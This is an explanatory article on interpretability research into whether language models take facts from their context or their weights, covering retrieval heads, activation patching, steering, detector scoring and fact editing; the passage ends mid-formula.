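# How language models justify facts recalled from retrieved or stored context

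## Where a model can find a fact, and how researchers trace it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and one of its uses is answering factual questions. The facts in its answers come from two places. One is the context, which is all the text the model can read while answering, including documents, instructions, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier words. The other is parametric knowledge, which the model gained in training and can state without any document. This knowledge is stored in the weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that make up the model. Many systems also produce a source report, which states where an answer came from and can be wrong even when the answer is right. The report may be a citation, an attribution line or a reply to a later question.

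Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, put simple factual questions to four models, two from the OLMo family and two from the Qwen family, with a one-sentence document in the context. They instructed the models to use a relevant document even when it conflicted with parametric knowledge, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. Afterwards they asked each model where its answer had come from, with "context" and "knowledge" as the possible replies. For the question "What is the capital of France?" the expected pattern looks like this:

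| Document in the context | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

Depending on the model and the type of document, 92% to 100% of runs fitted the pattern, except for the smaller OLMo model with an irrelevant fact. There the figure was 81–82%, mainly because the model sometimes refused to answer.

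"Paris" appears in three of the four rows. The sentences about Ottawa and snow cannot have supplied that answer, so in those rows it must have come from the weights. With the true document, both the context and the weights hold the answer, so it could have come from either. Only "Tokyo" can be traced from the answer alone, since a model would hardly produce it without the document. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) conclude in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that the text alone cannot settle whether a model used the document it cites. To find out, researchers have to look inside the model, or change something and see whether the answer changes.

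### From question to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for showing non-experts how these models work. After "The capital of France is", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.95 for "Paris" and almost 0 for "Tokyo". Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run can use only the model's weights and the text so far.

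The model computes the probabilities by passing the tokens through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, to which each layer adds its result. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream and its state at one layer and position an activation. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time.

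An attention head turns the residual stream at each position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To work out what to bring to position *t*, it compares the query there with the key at every position *i* up to *t*, and converts the results into weights:

weight(*t*, *i*) = exp(q_t · k_i / √m) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √m)

Here *m* is the number of entries in a key. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. Suppose the scaled comparison gives 3 for the document's "Paris" and 0 for two other tokens. The weights are then about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the output is mostly the value stored at "Paris", which can make "Paris" the most likely next token. Researchers call heads that copy from the context in this way retrieval heads.

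Through attention, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. If the document precedes the question, it can therefore affect the activations at the question's tokens, but the question cannot affect the activations at the document's tokens.

The MLP layer multiplies the vector at its position by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) describes a common interpretation of this layer as a store of facts, in which the first matrix holds patterns to match and the second holds what to add when a pattern matches. A pattern for "France" together with "capital" would then push the residual stream toward "Paris". Edits to the weights give this interpretation some support. After Benz and colleagues changed the weights of one layer in GPT2-XL, an older model,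 the model continued "Elon Musk was born in" with "Germany" instead of "South Africa", with no document in the prompt.

Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so the keys and values of a processed token never need recomputing. Software stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. Each new token then adds one key and one value per head and attends to everything in the cache. The cache takes up more memory as the text gets longer.

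The cache is useful for tracing facts because it holds more than the identity of the tokens. The same question, "What is the capital of France?", produces different cached vectors after a sentence about Paris than after a sentence about snow. An experimenter can copy, edit or delete those vectors without changing the visible text.

### Places that can hold the fact

Any capable current model has "Paris" in its weights. But this parametric knowledge stops where training stopped. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) list a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news among the things it lacks. They add that a model working from its weights cannot point to the passage that supports its answer, even when the answer is right.

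The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term that Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. Software first splits a collection of documents into chunks and indexes them. When a question comes in, a retriever searches the index, and the system adds the best matches to the context alongside the question. The model then answers with its weights unchanged. In newer agent systems, the model runs the searches itself and decides as it runs whether to search, what to search for and how often. For the France question, a good retriever might return an encyclopedia entry with "Paris" in its first line, while a bad one might return an article about French cheese. The model would very likely answer "Paris" in both cases.

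A user can also skip retrieval and paste in the text, up to the limit of the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can refer to when generating a response, including the response itself. The window for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released in September 2026, is one million tokens. That is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, based on the estimate in Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, so the sentence about Paris may be one among tens of thousands.

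Earlier turns of a conversation share the same window, so the user or the model may have mentioned Paris ten messages ago. When a conversation nears the window's limit, some applications have the model summarize it and continue from the summary, a step that Anthropic calls compaction. The summary can lose details, and whatever remains of the user's remark about Paris is in the model's wording.

Notes saved between sessions are part of the model's context, though they are easy to mistake for parametric knowledge. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday, the model writes it down, and on Thursday the application inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a broader system that can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026)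 stress in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, a survey of such systems, that the notes work through retrieval, without changing the model's weights. If a saved note contains the words "capital of France: Paris", anyone who can delete the note can test whether the answer depends on it.

### Tools for tracing an answer

The simplest intervention is masking, or ablation. The experimenter sets the output of one component to zero, or to its average over many texts, and checks whether the answer changes. If the context contains the "Tokyo" document and masking one attention head makes "Paris" replace "Tokyo" as the likely answer, that head helped to carry the document's content. With the "Paris" document, the same masking might change nothing, because the weights would supply "Paris" anyway.

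Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two further weaknesses of masking. One activation carries many kinds of information, such as the language of the sentence and the fact that it concerns a place, and masking destroys all of it. Other components may also compensate for the disabled one, which makes it look less important than it is. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda discuss, these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

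Activation patching is more selective. It uses two runs that differ in one respect, here whether the model is given the "Tokyo" or the "Paris" document. The experimenter saves the activations from the "Tokyo" run, then repeats the "Paris" run, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the same place. If the answer shifts toward "Tokyo", the copied activation carried the difference between the two documents. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where that difference travels. In an example without documents, Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

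Papers often express the size of the effect as a fraction. Van Dort and Heuss use

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a difference between the logits of two tokens, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Let the run with the true document be the clean one, with the logit of "Paris" 4 above that of "Tokyo", and let the run with the false document be the corrupted one, with "Paris" 4 below. Copying one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run brings "Paris" to 2 above "Tokyo". The score is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the difference.

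Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore "Paris". Copying in the other direction tests whether "Paris" depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these tests can disagree. If the answer requires two components working together, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back, even though corrupting either one ruins it. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged.

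Patching also works on the KV cache. After the model finished its answer, Afendulev and colleagues replaced the cached vectors of the question and answer with those from another run, then asked the model for its source. They made all the documents for a given fact the same length in tokens so that the vectors would line up.

Steering pushes activations in a chosen direction. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) divides it into three steps: choose a concept, compute a direction for it from contrasting examples, and add that direction at particular layers while the model generates text. In the France example, the concept could be "the document supports the answer". The experimenter averages the activations over many runs with a supporting document, does the same for runs with an irrelevant one, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is the direction *d*. During a new run,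 each activation *h* becomes *h* + α*d*, where α sets the strength. With the "Tokyo" document in the context, a negative α pushes the model away from the document, and the steering works if the model answers "Paris".

Pushing a model hard enough in any direction can disturb it, so careful studies, including the one by Afendulev and colleagues, also test random directions of equal length for comparison. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering with a given direction can work on some inputs but have a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on others. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats this result as a safety concern.

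An entailment model is a separate model that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the premise supports the hypothesis. Given the premise "The capital of France is Paris" and the answer "France's capital is Paris", it should find support. The sentence about snow does not support the answer, and the "Tokyo" sentence contradicts it. Checks of this kind are the most common way to evaluate citations. Because they use only the text and do not examine the inside of the answering model, they cannot detect when the model recalled an answer from its weights while a matching document happened to be in the context. Citation faithfulness also requires that the cited document influenced the answer.

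### Scoring a detector

Many studies end with a detector, which scores each answer higher the more likely it is to have come from the document. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three "Paris" answers came from the document and scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, while two came from the weights and scored 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a document answer and a weights answer, the document answer scores higher in all but one, the pair of 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect sorting would give 1.

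When the detector has to answer yes or no, its balanced accuracy is the mean of its hit rates on positive and negative cases. If 90 of 100 answers come from the document and 10 from the weights, a detector that labels everything "document" is right 90% of the time, but its hit rates are 100% and 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing. A detector that recognizes 81 of the 90 and 6 of the 10 is right only 87% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75.

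Suppose a model has the true document in its context, answers "Paris", and reports "context" as its source. The dialogue doesn't show whether the model copied the answer from the document or recalled it from its weights. It also doesn't show what produced the report, which could have come from some record of that process, a second reading of the document, or a habit of replying "context" whenever a document agrees with the answer. A model with that habit would be right in some runs and wrong in others, but the dialogue would be identical in both, so it can't show whether the report matches how the model produced the answer.

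## Looking a fact up in the context

A model could take a fact from its context by lookup or by reconstruction. In lookup, the model finds a place in the context and copies its content to the output unchanged, much as a database returns a record. In reconstruction, the model assembles the answer from several partial cues.

The idea of reconstruction comes from the psychology of human memory. In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described experiments in which people retold material such as Native American folk tales and reports of sporting events, each working from the previous person's version. Details dropped out, and what survived depended on what people already knew. Later experiments produced the effect on a smaller scale with word lists. After hearing "bed", "rest", "tired", "dream" and other related words, people recall "sleep", which was not on the list, about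 as often as the words that were. Around half of them are sure they heard it.

When a model has looked a fact up in its context, it can correctly report the source by naming one place. If it reconstructed the fact instead, it may have several places to name, and some of the answer may have come from prior knowledge.

If a model looks a fact up in the context, some component should read from the place that holds the fact while the model writes the answer. Disabling that component, but not similar ones, should stop the model from giving the answer. Replacing the fact at that place should change the answer to match (the substitution test). Evidence for reconstruction would be an answer that loses one piece at a time as the experimenter removes cues, or that contains material found nowhere in the context. Finding many active components is not enough to show reconstruction, since they may all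 be reading the same place.

### Retrieval heads

The induction head is the simplest copying mechanism researchers have found in language models. It is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, illustrate it with the bird name "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears again later in the text, an induction head at that position attends to the earlier "ax" and makes the model more likely to predict "ax" next.

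This works only if a token repeats. A question may share few words with the sentence that answers it, so answering needs a looser match. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes such a match in three small models that labeled examples as one of two classes. The heads that fetched the label behaved like induction heads, except that they matched an example's class instead of a token.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for attention heads that copy an answer from anywhere in a long text. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the experimenter inserts a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. One needle recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out as the top activity in San Francisco. Wu and colleagues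 checked by hand that the models could not give these answers from their own knowledge. They ran about 600 tests on each model, combining three sets of needles and haystacks, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and 10 positions for the needle.

As the model writes its answer, a head earns credit for a token if the token belongs to the needle and the head's strongest attention falls on that same token inside the needle. If *k* is the set of needle tokens and *g_h* the set of tokens credited to head *h*, then

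retrieval score(*h*) = |*g_h* ∩ *k*| / |*k*|

The needle "The best thing is eating a sandwich in Dolores Park" has ten tokens if each word counts as one. A head that gets credit for every word except "Dolores" scores 0.9, and a head that gets credit only for "Dolores" and "Park" scores 0.2. If a head attends mostly to "sandwich" while the model is writing "Dolores", it gets no credit at that step.

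Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over all the tests and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified in each model, and 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. Some of the retrieval heads were active in every test, 12 in a version of Llama-2-7B and 36 in a version of Yi-6B. Weaker ones responded only to certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park".

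These heads seem to form early in training. Their scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with their scores in its later versions, even after training for chat or for longer contexts. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) similarly found that one design of a 0.6-billion-parameter model had four retrieval heads on average after initial training and seven after continued training, including all of the earlier ones.

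A high score shows that a head was attending to the right place, but the model might have produced the same answer without it. Wu and colleagues tested this by masking heads. When they masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. One Llama-2 model with its retrieval heads masked gave a fluent but incorrect answer, suggesting going to the beach in San Francisco.

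Bayram (2026) ran a cleaner version of this test in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* The needle was a passphrase of five random characters, which a model could not have learned in training or guessed from the surrounding text. In OLMo-2-7B, masking the 87 detected retrieval heads cut accuracy from 100% to 0%, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. This is close to ideal evidence for lookup, because the answer was in only one place in the context and the model could not produce it without the heads that read from that place.

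Wu and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes into three types. In incomplete retrieval, the answer left out part of the needle, such as the park. In hallucination, the model made something up while its retrieval heads attended mainly to the first token of the text, as heads often do when there is nothing relevant to attend to. In wrong extraction, the heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the haystack, so the model returned irrelevant text from the context. Wrong extraction and some hallucinations occurred even without masking.

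Retrieval heads also matter for more ordinary questions. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on questions about news articles too recent to be in its training data. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads made no significant difference.

Masking retrieval heads barely changed the scores, however, when the model answered without written reasoning on three standard benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts) and GSM8K (math word problems). Wu and colleagues suggest that the answers came mostly from the model's weights. That explanation fits MMLU better than GSM8K, where the model has to get the numbers from the question in its context.

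Masking the same heads badly hurt the model's performance when it wrote out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought). It missed details in the question and made up others. Each step of written reasoning refers back to the question and to earlier steps, so a model can look up a fact in text it wrote earlier, whatever the fact's original source.

### Which heads do the work

The retrieval score rewards only exact copying. A head that found the right passage would get no credit if the model then put the answer in different words. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measured how much attention flows from the question to the relevant passage:

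query-focused score(*h*) = (1/|*q*|) Σ_t Σ_d A_h(*t* → *d*)

*t* runs over the tokens of the question *q*, *d* runs over the tokens of the relevant passage, and A_h is the attention weight between *t* and *d*. If a question's three tokens place 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 of their attention on the passage, the head scores 0.3.

Zhang and colleagues picked out these query-focused heads using only 70 realistic questions about long texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, 8 of the top 32 were also among the top 32 by the copying score. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the 32 copying heads did much less harm, even though needle tests had been used to select them, unlike the query-focused heads.

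Bayram also found that the choice of heads depends on the scoring method, so a published list of a model's retrieval heads partly reflects the method used to find them. Of the heads selected by at least one of two methods, only 22% in a Qwen model and 47% in an OLMo model were selected by both.

Both scores average over many tests, which hides changes from one token to the next. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which heads met the copying condition at each step of an answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads met it at a typical step, but 238 met it at least once. Of the heads that met it at either of two neighboring steps, only 28% met it at both.

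To see whether these momentary heads mattered, Lin and colleagues ran each step once, discarded the token, masked the heads that had been active and ran the step again. This hurt performance far more than masking the same number of heads from a fixed top-ranked list. As they masked more of the active heads, other heads took over, including several from the fixed list, but accuracy still fell from 100% to 0% once they masked 20.

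Some of that difference follows from the design, because the experimenters chose the active heads by looking at the step they were about to disrupt, and many heads on a fixed list would have been inactive at that step anyway. Still, the experiment shows that copying doesn't rely on one small, permanent set of heads. Copying is still a form of lookup, since each active head attends most strongly to the token that the model writes next.

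### Finding a fact without using it

Longer contexts make lookup harder, partly because each head divides its attention among more tokens. In the earlier numerical example, a token with a scaled comparison of 3 received about 91% of a head's attention when the two other tokens were at 0. With 1,000 other tokens at 0, it would receive only about 2%, although it would still rank first.

In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a task where Qwen3-8B had to follow a path through a list of links, looking up one link at a time. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy per step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The query-focused heads still ranked the right link among the top 5% at most steps, but attention on it dropped sharply, so in effect the model hardly used it.

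Their remedy strengthens the signal while the model is generating text. It finds the tokens that the query-focused heads attend to most and adds log β to those tokens' scaled comparisons in every attention head. This multiplies the tokens' weights by β before all the weights are adjusted to sum to one. With β = 5, the token in the example would go from 2% of the attention to about 9%. The method improved results on two long-context benchmarks by up to a relative 25% at 128,000 tokens, without further training.

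Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, changed the attention directly. They gave Llama-3.2-3B a question and 20 documents, of which only one contained the answer, and identified the heads that attended most to that document. The results show how much depends on a few heads:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All 20 documents, no intervention | 59% |
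| All 20, more attention to the relevant one in 20 heads | up to 91.6% |
| All 20, less attention to the relevant one in 20 heads | down to 32.0% |
| Only the relevant document | 84.7% |
| Only the 19 irrelevant documents | 27.6% |

With attention turned down, the model did almost as badly as if the relevant document had not been there. A document in the context can therefore contain the answer but have little influence on what the model writes. The last row shows that the model didn't need the relevant document for more than a quarter of the questions, presumably because the answer was already stored in its weights.

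Training can also strengthen these heads. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) had a model answer the same prompts with its retrieval heads active and with them masked, then trained it to prefer the answers it gave with them active. At 128,000 tokens, the average score of Llama-3.1-8B on a long-context benchmark rose from 46.40 to 48.68. Its score for writing answers with citations rose from 3.09 to 5.25, a large relative gain from a very low base. Qwen3-8B gained only 0.89 points on average at that length, and masking random heads to make the training data worked slightly better, so its gain can't be attributed to retrieval heads in particular.

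### Picking the right entry from a list

A needle is easy to tell apart from its haystack. In a price list or the minutes of a meeting, many entries look alike, and the model has to pick the one that matches the question. Suppose the context reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, describe three ways in which a model could get to "tea":

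- The positional mechanism uses the fact that Tim is in the fourth clause and fetches the drink or food from the fourth clause.
- The lexical mechanism uses the name "Tim" and fetches whatever the text pairs with it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the word "tea".

The reflexive mechanism matters when the question runs the other way, as in "Who loves tea?" Attention only reaches backward, so the activations at "Tim" can't contain anything about the later word "tea", and the model can't find Tim by searching for a name marked with "tea". It can instead use a pointer back to "Tim" stored in the activations at "tea".

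Since all three mechanisms give the same answer in normal use, Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with activation patching. They wrote a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They then copied the activation at the last token of this second prompt into the run on the original prompt, at the layer just before the model fetches its answer. Each mechanism now predicts a different result:

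| Information that the copied activation carries | Where it leads in the original text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Second clause" (positional) | Joe's clause | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | Ann's clause | ale |
| Pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | the word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tim's clause | tea |

The copied activation in the reflexive row might have contained the answer "pie" itself instead of a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the answer in the second text to a word that was missing from the original, such as "cod". After the patch, the model did not answer "cod", but when they patched one layer later, it did. So at the earlier layer the activation held only a pointer to a word, and the original text did not contain that word. This is strong evidence for lookup, because it shows that the activation encodes the answer's location before it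 encodes the answer.

Position explains the models' answers less well as the list gets longer. Earlier studies found that it explained them with two or three entries, but the fit was already poor with seven. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used 20. In Gemma-2-2B, position still decided the answer for the first and last entries, but in the middle of the list it accounted for only about 20% of the results. Many other answers came from entries close to the patched position, as if the positional signal were only approximate. The lexical and reflexive signals stayed precise and partly compensated for this. The lexical signal mattered most when the answer came last in its clause, and the reflexive signal when it came first.

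A simple formula captures the combination. For each entry *i* in the list, it adds up a score:

score(*i*) = w_pos · N(*i*; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [*i* = i_L] + w_ref · [*i* = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve around i_P whose width σ varies along the list and is large in the middle. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the *w* terms are weights fitted to data. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, compared with 0.50 for treating all entries as equally likely.

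Gur-Arieh and colleagues then put filler sentences between the entries, up to 10,000 tokens in all. The pattern still held when the text was ten times longer. With more filler than that, the lexical signal weakened and the positional one blurred over the first half of the list, except at the first entry. They suggest this could help explain why models often miss facts in the middle of a long context.

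The search therefore resembles reconstruction in that it combines several imperfect cues, but the cues only determine which entry the model reads. The content still comes from a single entry, so a failed search tends to return a real item that belongs to someone else. If the model wrongly answers "pie" for Tim, a check that only looks for the word in the context will miss the error, because "pie" does appear there.

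The mix of mechanisms also depends on how a model represents position. Most open models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match between them depends partly on how far apart they are. Some dimensions rotate quickly and others slowly. When Bayram set the 32 slowest of 128 dimensions to zero in the retrieval heads, accuracy on the needle test fell from 100% to 18%. Setting 32 random dimensions to zero left it at 98%. Copying over long distances seems to depend on the slow dimensions, which still distinguish positions that are far apart.

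Newer models often vary RoPE between layers or omit it from some. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, applied the patching test to 22 models. Position was the most common mechanism in all 13 models that used RoPE uniformly, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism was the most common in each of the other nine. Among answers that fitted one of the three mechanisms, position accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in Gemma-4 2B.

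These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared two small models trained with the same settings. The standard model used RoPE in every layer. In the hybrid, half of the layers used RoPE but could attend only to nearby tokens, and the other half could attend to the whole text but had no position encoding. When the task was to return all the values stored under one key, the hybrid scored 80.8% and the standard model 35.0%. The standard model did better when the context held four different keys and the task was to return the value for just one. Each key was a string of four words, and when the keys shared two of those words, the hybrid scored 57.4% and the standard model 84.6%. The hybrid was more likely to confuse similar entries, which would be a problem when searching a folder of nearly identical contracts.

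### Where recall stops being lookup

The claim that context recall is lookup is most accurate when the answer appears word for word in one place, as with Bayram's passphrases. It needs qualifying for paraphrases and for questions that require combining passages, and it is false when the answer contains something that isn't in the context.

Feucht and colleagues studied what happens when a model changes the wording. Besides induction heads that copy single tokens, they found concept induction heads, which carry a whole word or name. To detect them, they patched each head's output at the position just before a multi-token word and measured whether the word's second token became more likely. A head that carried only the first token would have little effect on the second.

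Masking the token heads in Llama-2-7B left it unable to copy strings of random tokens, but it could still translate a list of words. Masking the concept heads made it worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy random tokens. When Feucht and colleagues masked 32 token heads and had the model copy a sentence exactly, it paraphrased instead, turning "in many cases have caught myself" into "have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8B, with the same number of heads masked, rewrote a Python loop as a one-line expression with the same meaning.

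When a model paraphrases a passage, the wording changes, but that one passage can supply the whole meaning. Paraphrase is therefore neither strict lookup nor reconstruction. Removing the passage should remove the answer, but a method that traces sources only by matching words could miss the link between them, as could a retrieval score based on exact copies.

Some questions require facts from two passages. Suppose one passage says that Ada's sister is Bea, another says that Bea lives in Oslo, and the question is where Ada's sister lives. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) calls the linking item, here Bea, the bridge entity. A model can answer with two lookups, first finding "Bea" and then using it to find "Oslo". If it writes out its reasoning, "Bea" becomes part of the context and is available for the second lookup. The answer depends on both passages, so citing only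 the one that contains "Oslo" would leave out half of the support.

Experiments on such questions fit this account but don't prove it. Lin and colleagues repeated their masking test on HotpotQA, whose questions require several supporting facts. Different heads attended to those facts at different stages of the answer, and, as before, masking the currently active heads hurt performance more than masking a fixed set. But for this test they had to drop the copying condition and count any head that attended strongly to the supporting facts. The results therefore show that the model needed to read those passages, but not that it copied from each one.

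A model can have the right retrieval heads and still answer incorrectly. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, trained models on real and artificial versions of long-context tasks, including questions that link three facts. Models that performed well had developed certain retrieval heads, but some models trained on artificial data had largely the same heads and still performed worse. Zhao and colleagues could improve a weak model by copying in the activity of the shared heads from a stronger one, which suggests that the weak model used those heads less effectively.

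Some questions have answers that no passage contains. If one passage says that Ada was born in 1950 and another that Bea was born in 1962, the age difference is 12 years, but "12" appears in neither. The model may look up both dates, but it has to calculate the difference, which is by definition reconstruction even when the result is accurate.

The lookup account is hardest to apply when a model retrieves part of a fact and fills in the rest with a plausible guess. When Wu and colleagues masked only the strongest retrieval heads, the weaker ones still recovered part of the needle, such as the sandwich but not the park. As they masked more heads, the model invented answers more often. This resembles Bartlett's retellings, in which details disappeared and familiar material replaced them. In the same way, a model might replace a word it misreads in an old conversation with a more likely one.

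Evidence that models blend the context with knowledge from their weights is limited, because Wu and colleagues counted omissions and inventions as separate errors and did not measure how often one answer contained both. But such blends are plausible, since a model can retrieve half a fact and can produce a fluent sentence without the rest. Suppose a model recommended eating a sandwich at the Golden Gate Bridge, taking the sandwich from the document and the bridge from its weights. Neither "context" nor "knowledge" would accurately describe the source of the whole answer.

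## Recalling a fact from the weights, and choosing between the two

Without a document, a model has to answer from the question and its weights alone. The prompt "The capital of France is" contains a subject (France) and a relation (has as its capital), and the model has to supply the missing attribute (Paris). Most research on this kind of recall uses short prompts with one-token answers, because these let researchers follow the computation from position to position.

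### From the subject to the answer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the activations that matter most when GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls a fact. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching in which the corrupted run has random noise added to the vectors for the subject. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the noise obscures the subject and makes "Seattle" less likely. They then restored one activation at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

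Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation recovered up to 8.7 points, with the largest recovery in a middle layer at the last token of the subject. Restoring only an MLP layer's output there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers recall facts about the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

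This conclusion fits the view that MLP layers store facts, which *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates with a simplified case. Real models represent far more features than they have neurons, so they spread features over many neurons, an arrangement researchers call superposition.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the steps by which GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J recall a fact. First, the early MLP layers add many related attributes to the representation at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the tokens that GPT-2 XL represented most strongly there included "Marvel", "Avenger", "suit" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens at this position also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Setting the output of ten consecutive early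 MLP layers to zero cut that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

Next, the last token of the prompt takes in the relation, then extracts the matching attribute from the enriched subject. Geva and colleagues showed this by preventing the last token from attending to other positions over several layers. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, while blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45% and had its largest effect in earlier layers.

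Attention layers do most of the extraction. In GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention layer had the final answer as its top token for 68.2% of the questions, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens represented at the subject, so attention doesn't just pass on the strongest candidate. In 30% of these cases, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer, so even in these older models, the MLP layers don't hold all the facts.

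Newer models differ more. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 17 models. GPT and Llama models fitted the earlier account, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the early attention layers contributed more than the MLP layers at the subject's last token. The evidence was mixed, because restoring the early attention outputs had a large effect in the Qwen models but canceling them after a restoration had little. When Choe and colleagues then set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero, the results again pointed to attention. The four models they describe in most detail have at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for much larger ones.

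### Is recall from the weights a lookup?

Recall would be lookup if one component stored the link between France and Paris and returned "Paris" when given "France". It would be reconstruction if several components each made "Paris" somewhat more likely, and it became the answer only when their contributions were added together.

The best evidence for lookup comes from editing. Meng and colleagues treated the second matrix of an MLP layer as a memory *W* that turns a key *k*, which identifies the subject, into a value *v*, which holds facts about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they computed a key k\* from the layer's activity at the end of "Space Needle". They then searched for a value v\* that made the model answer "Paris", and changed the matrix to

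Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

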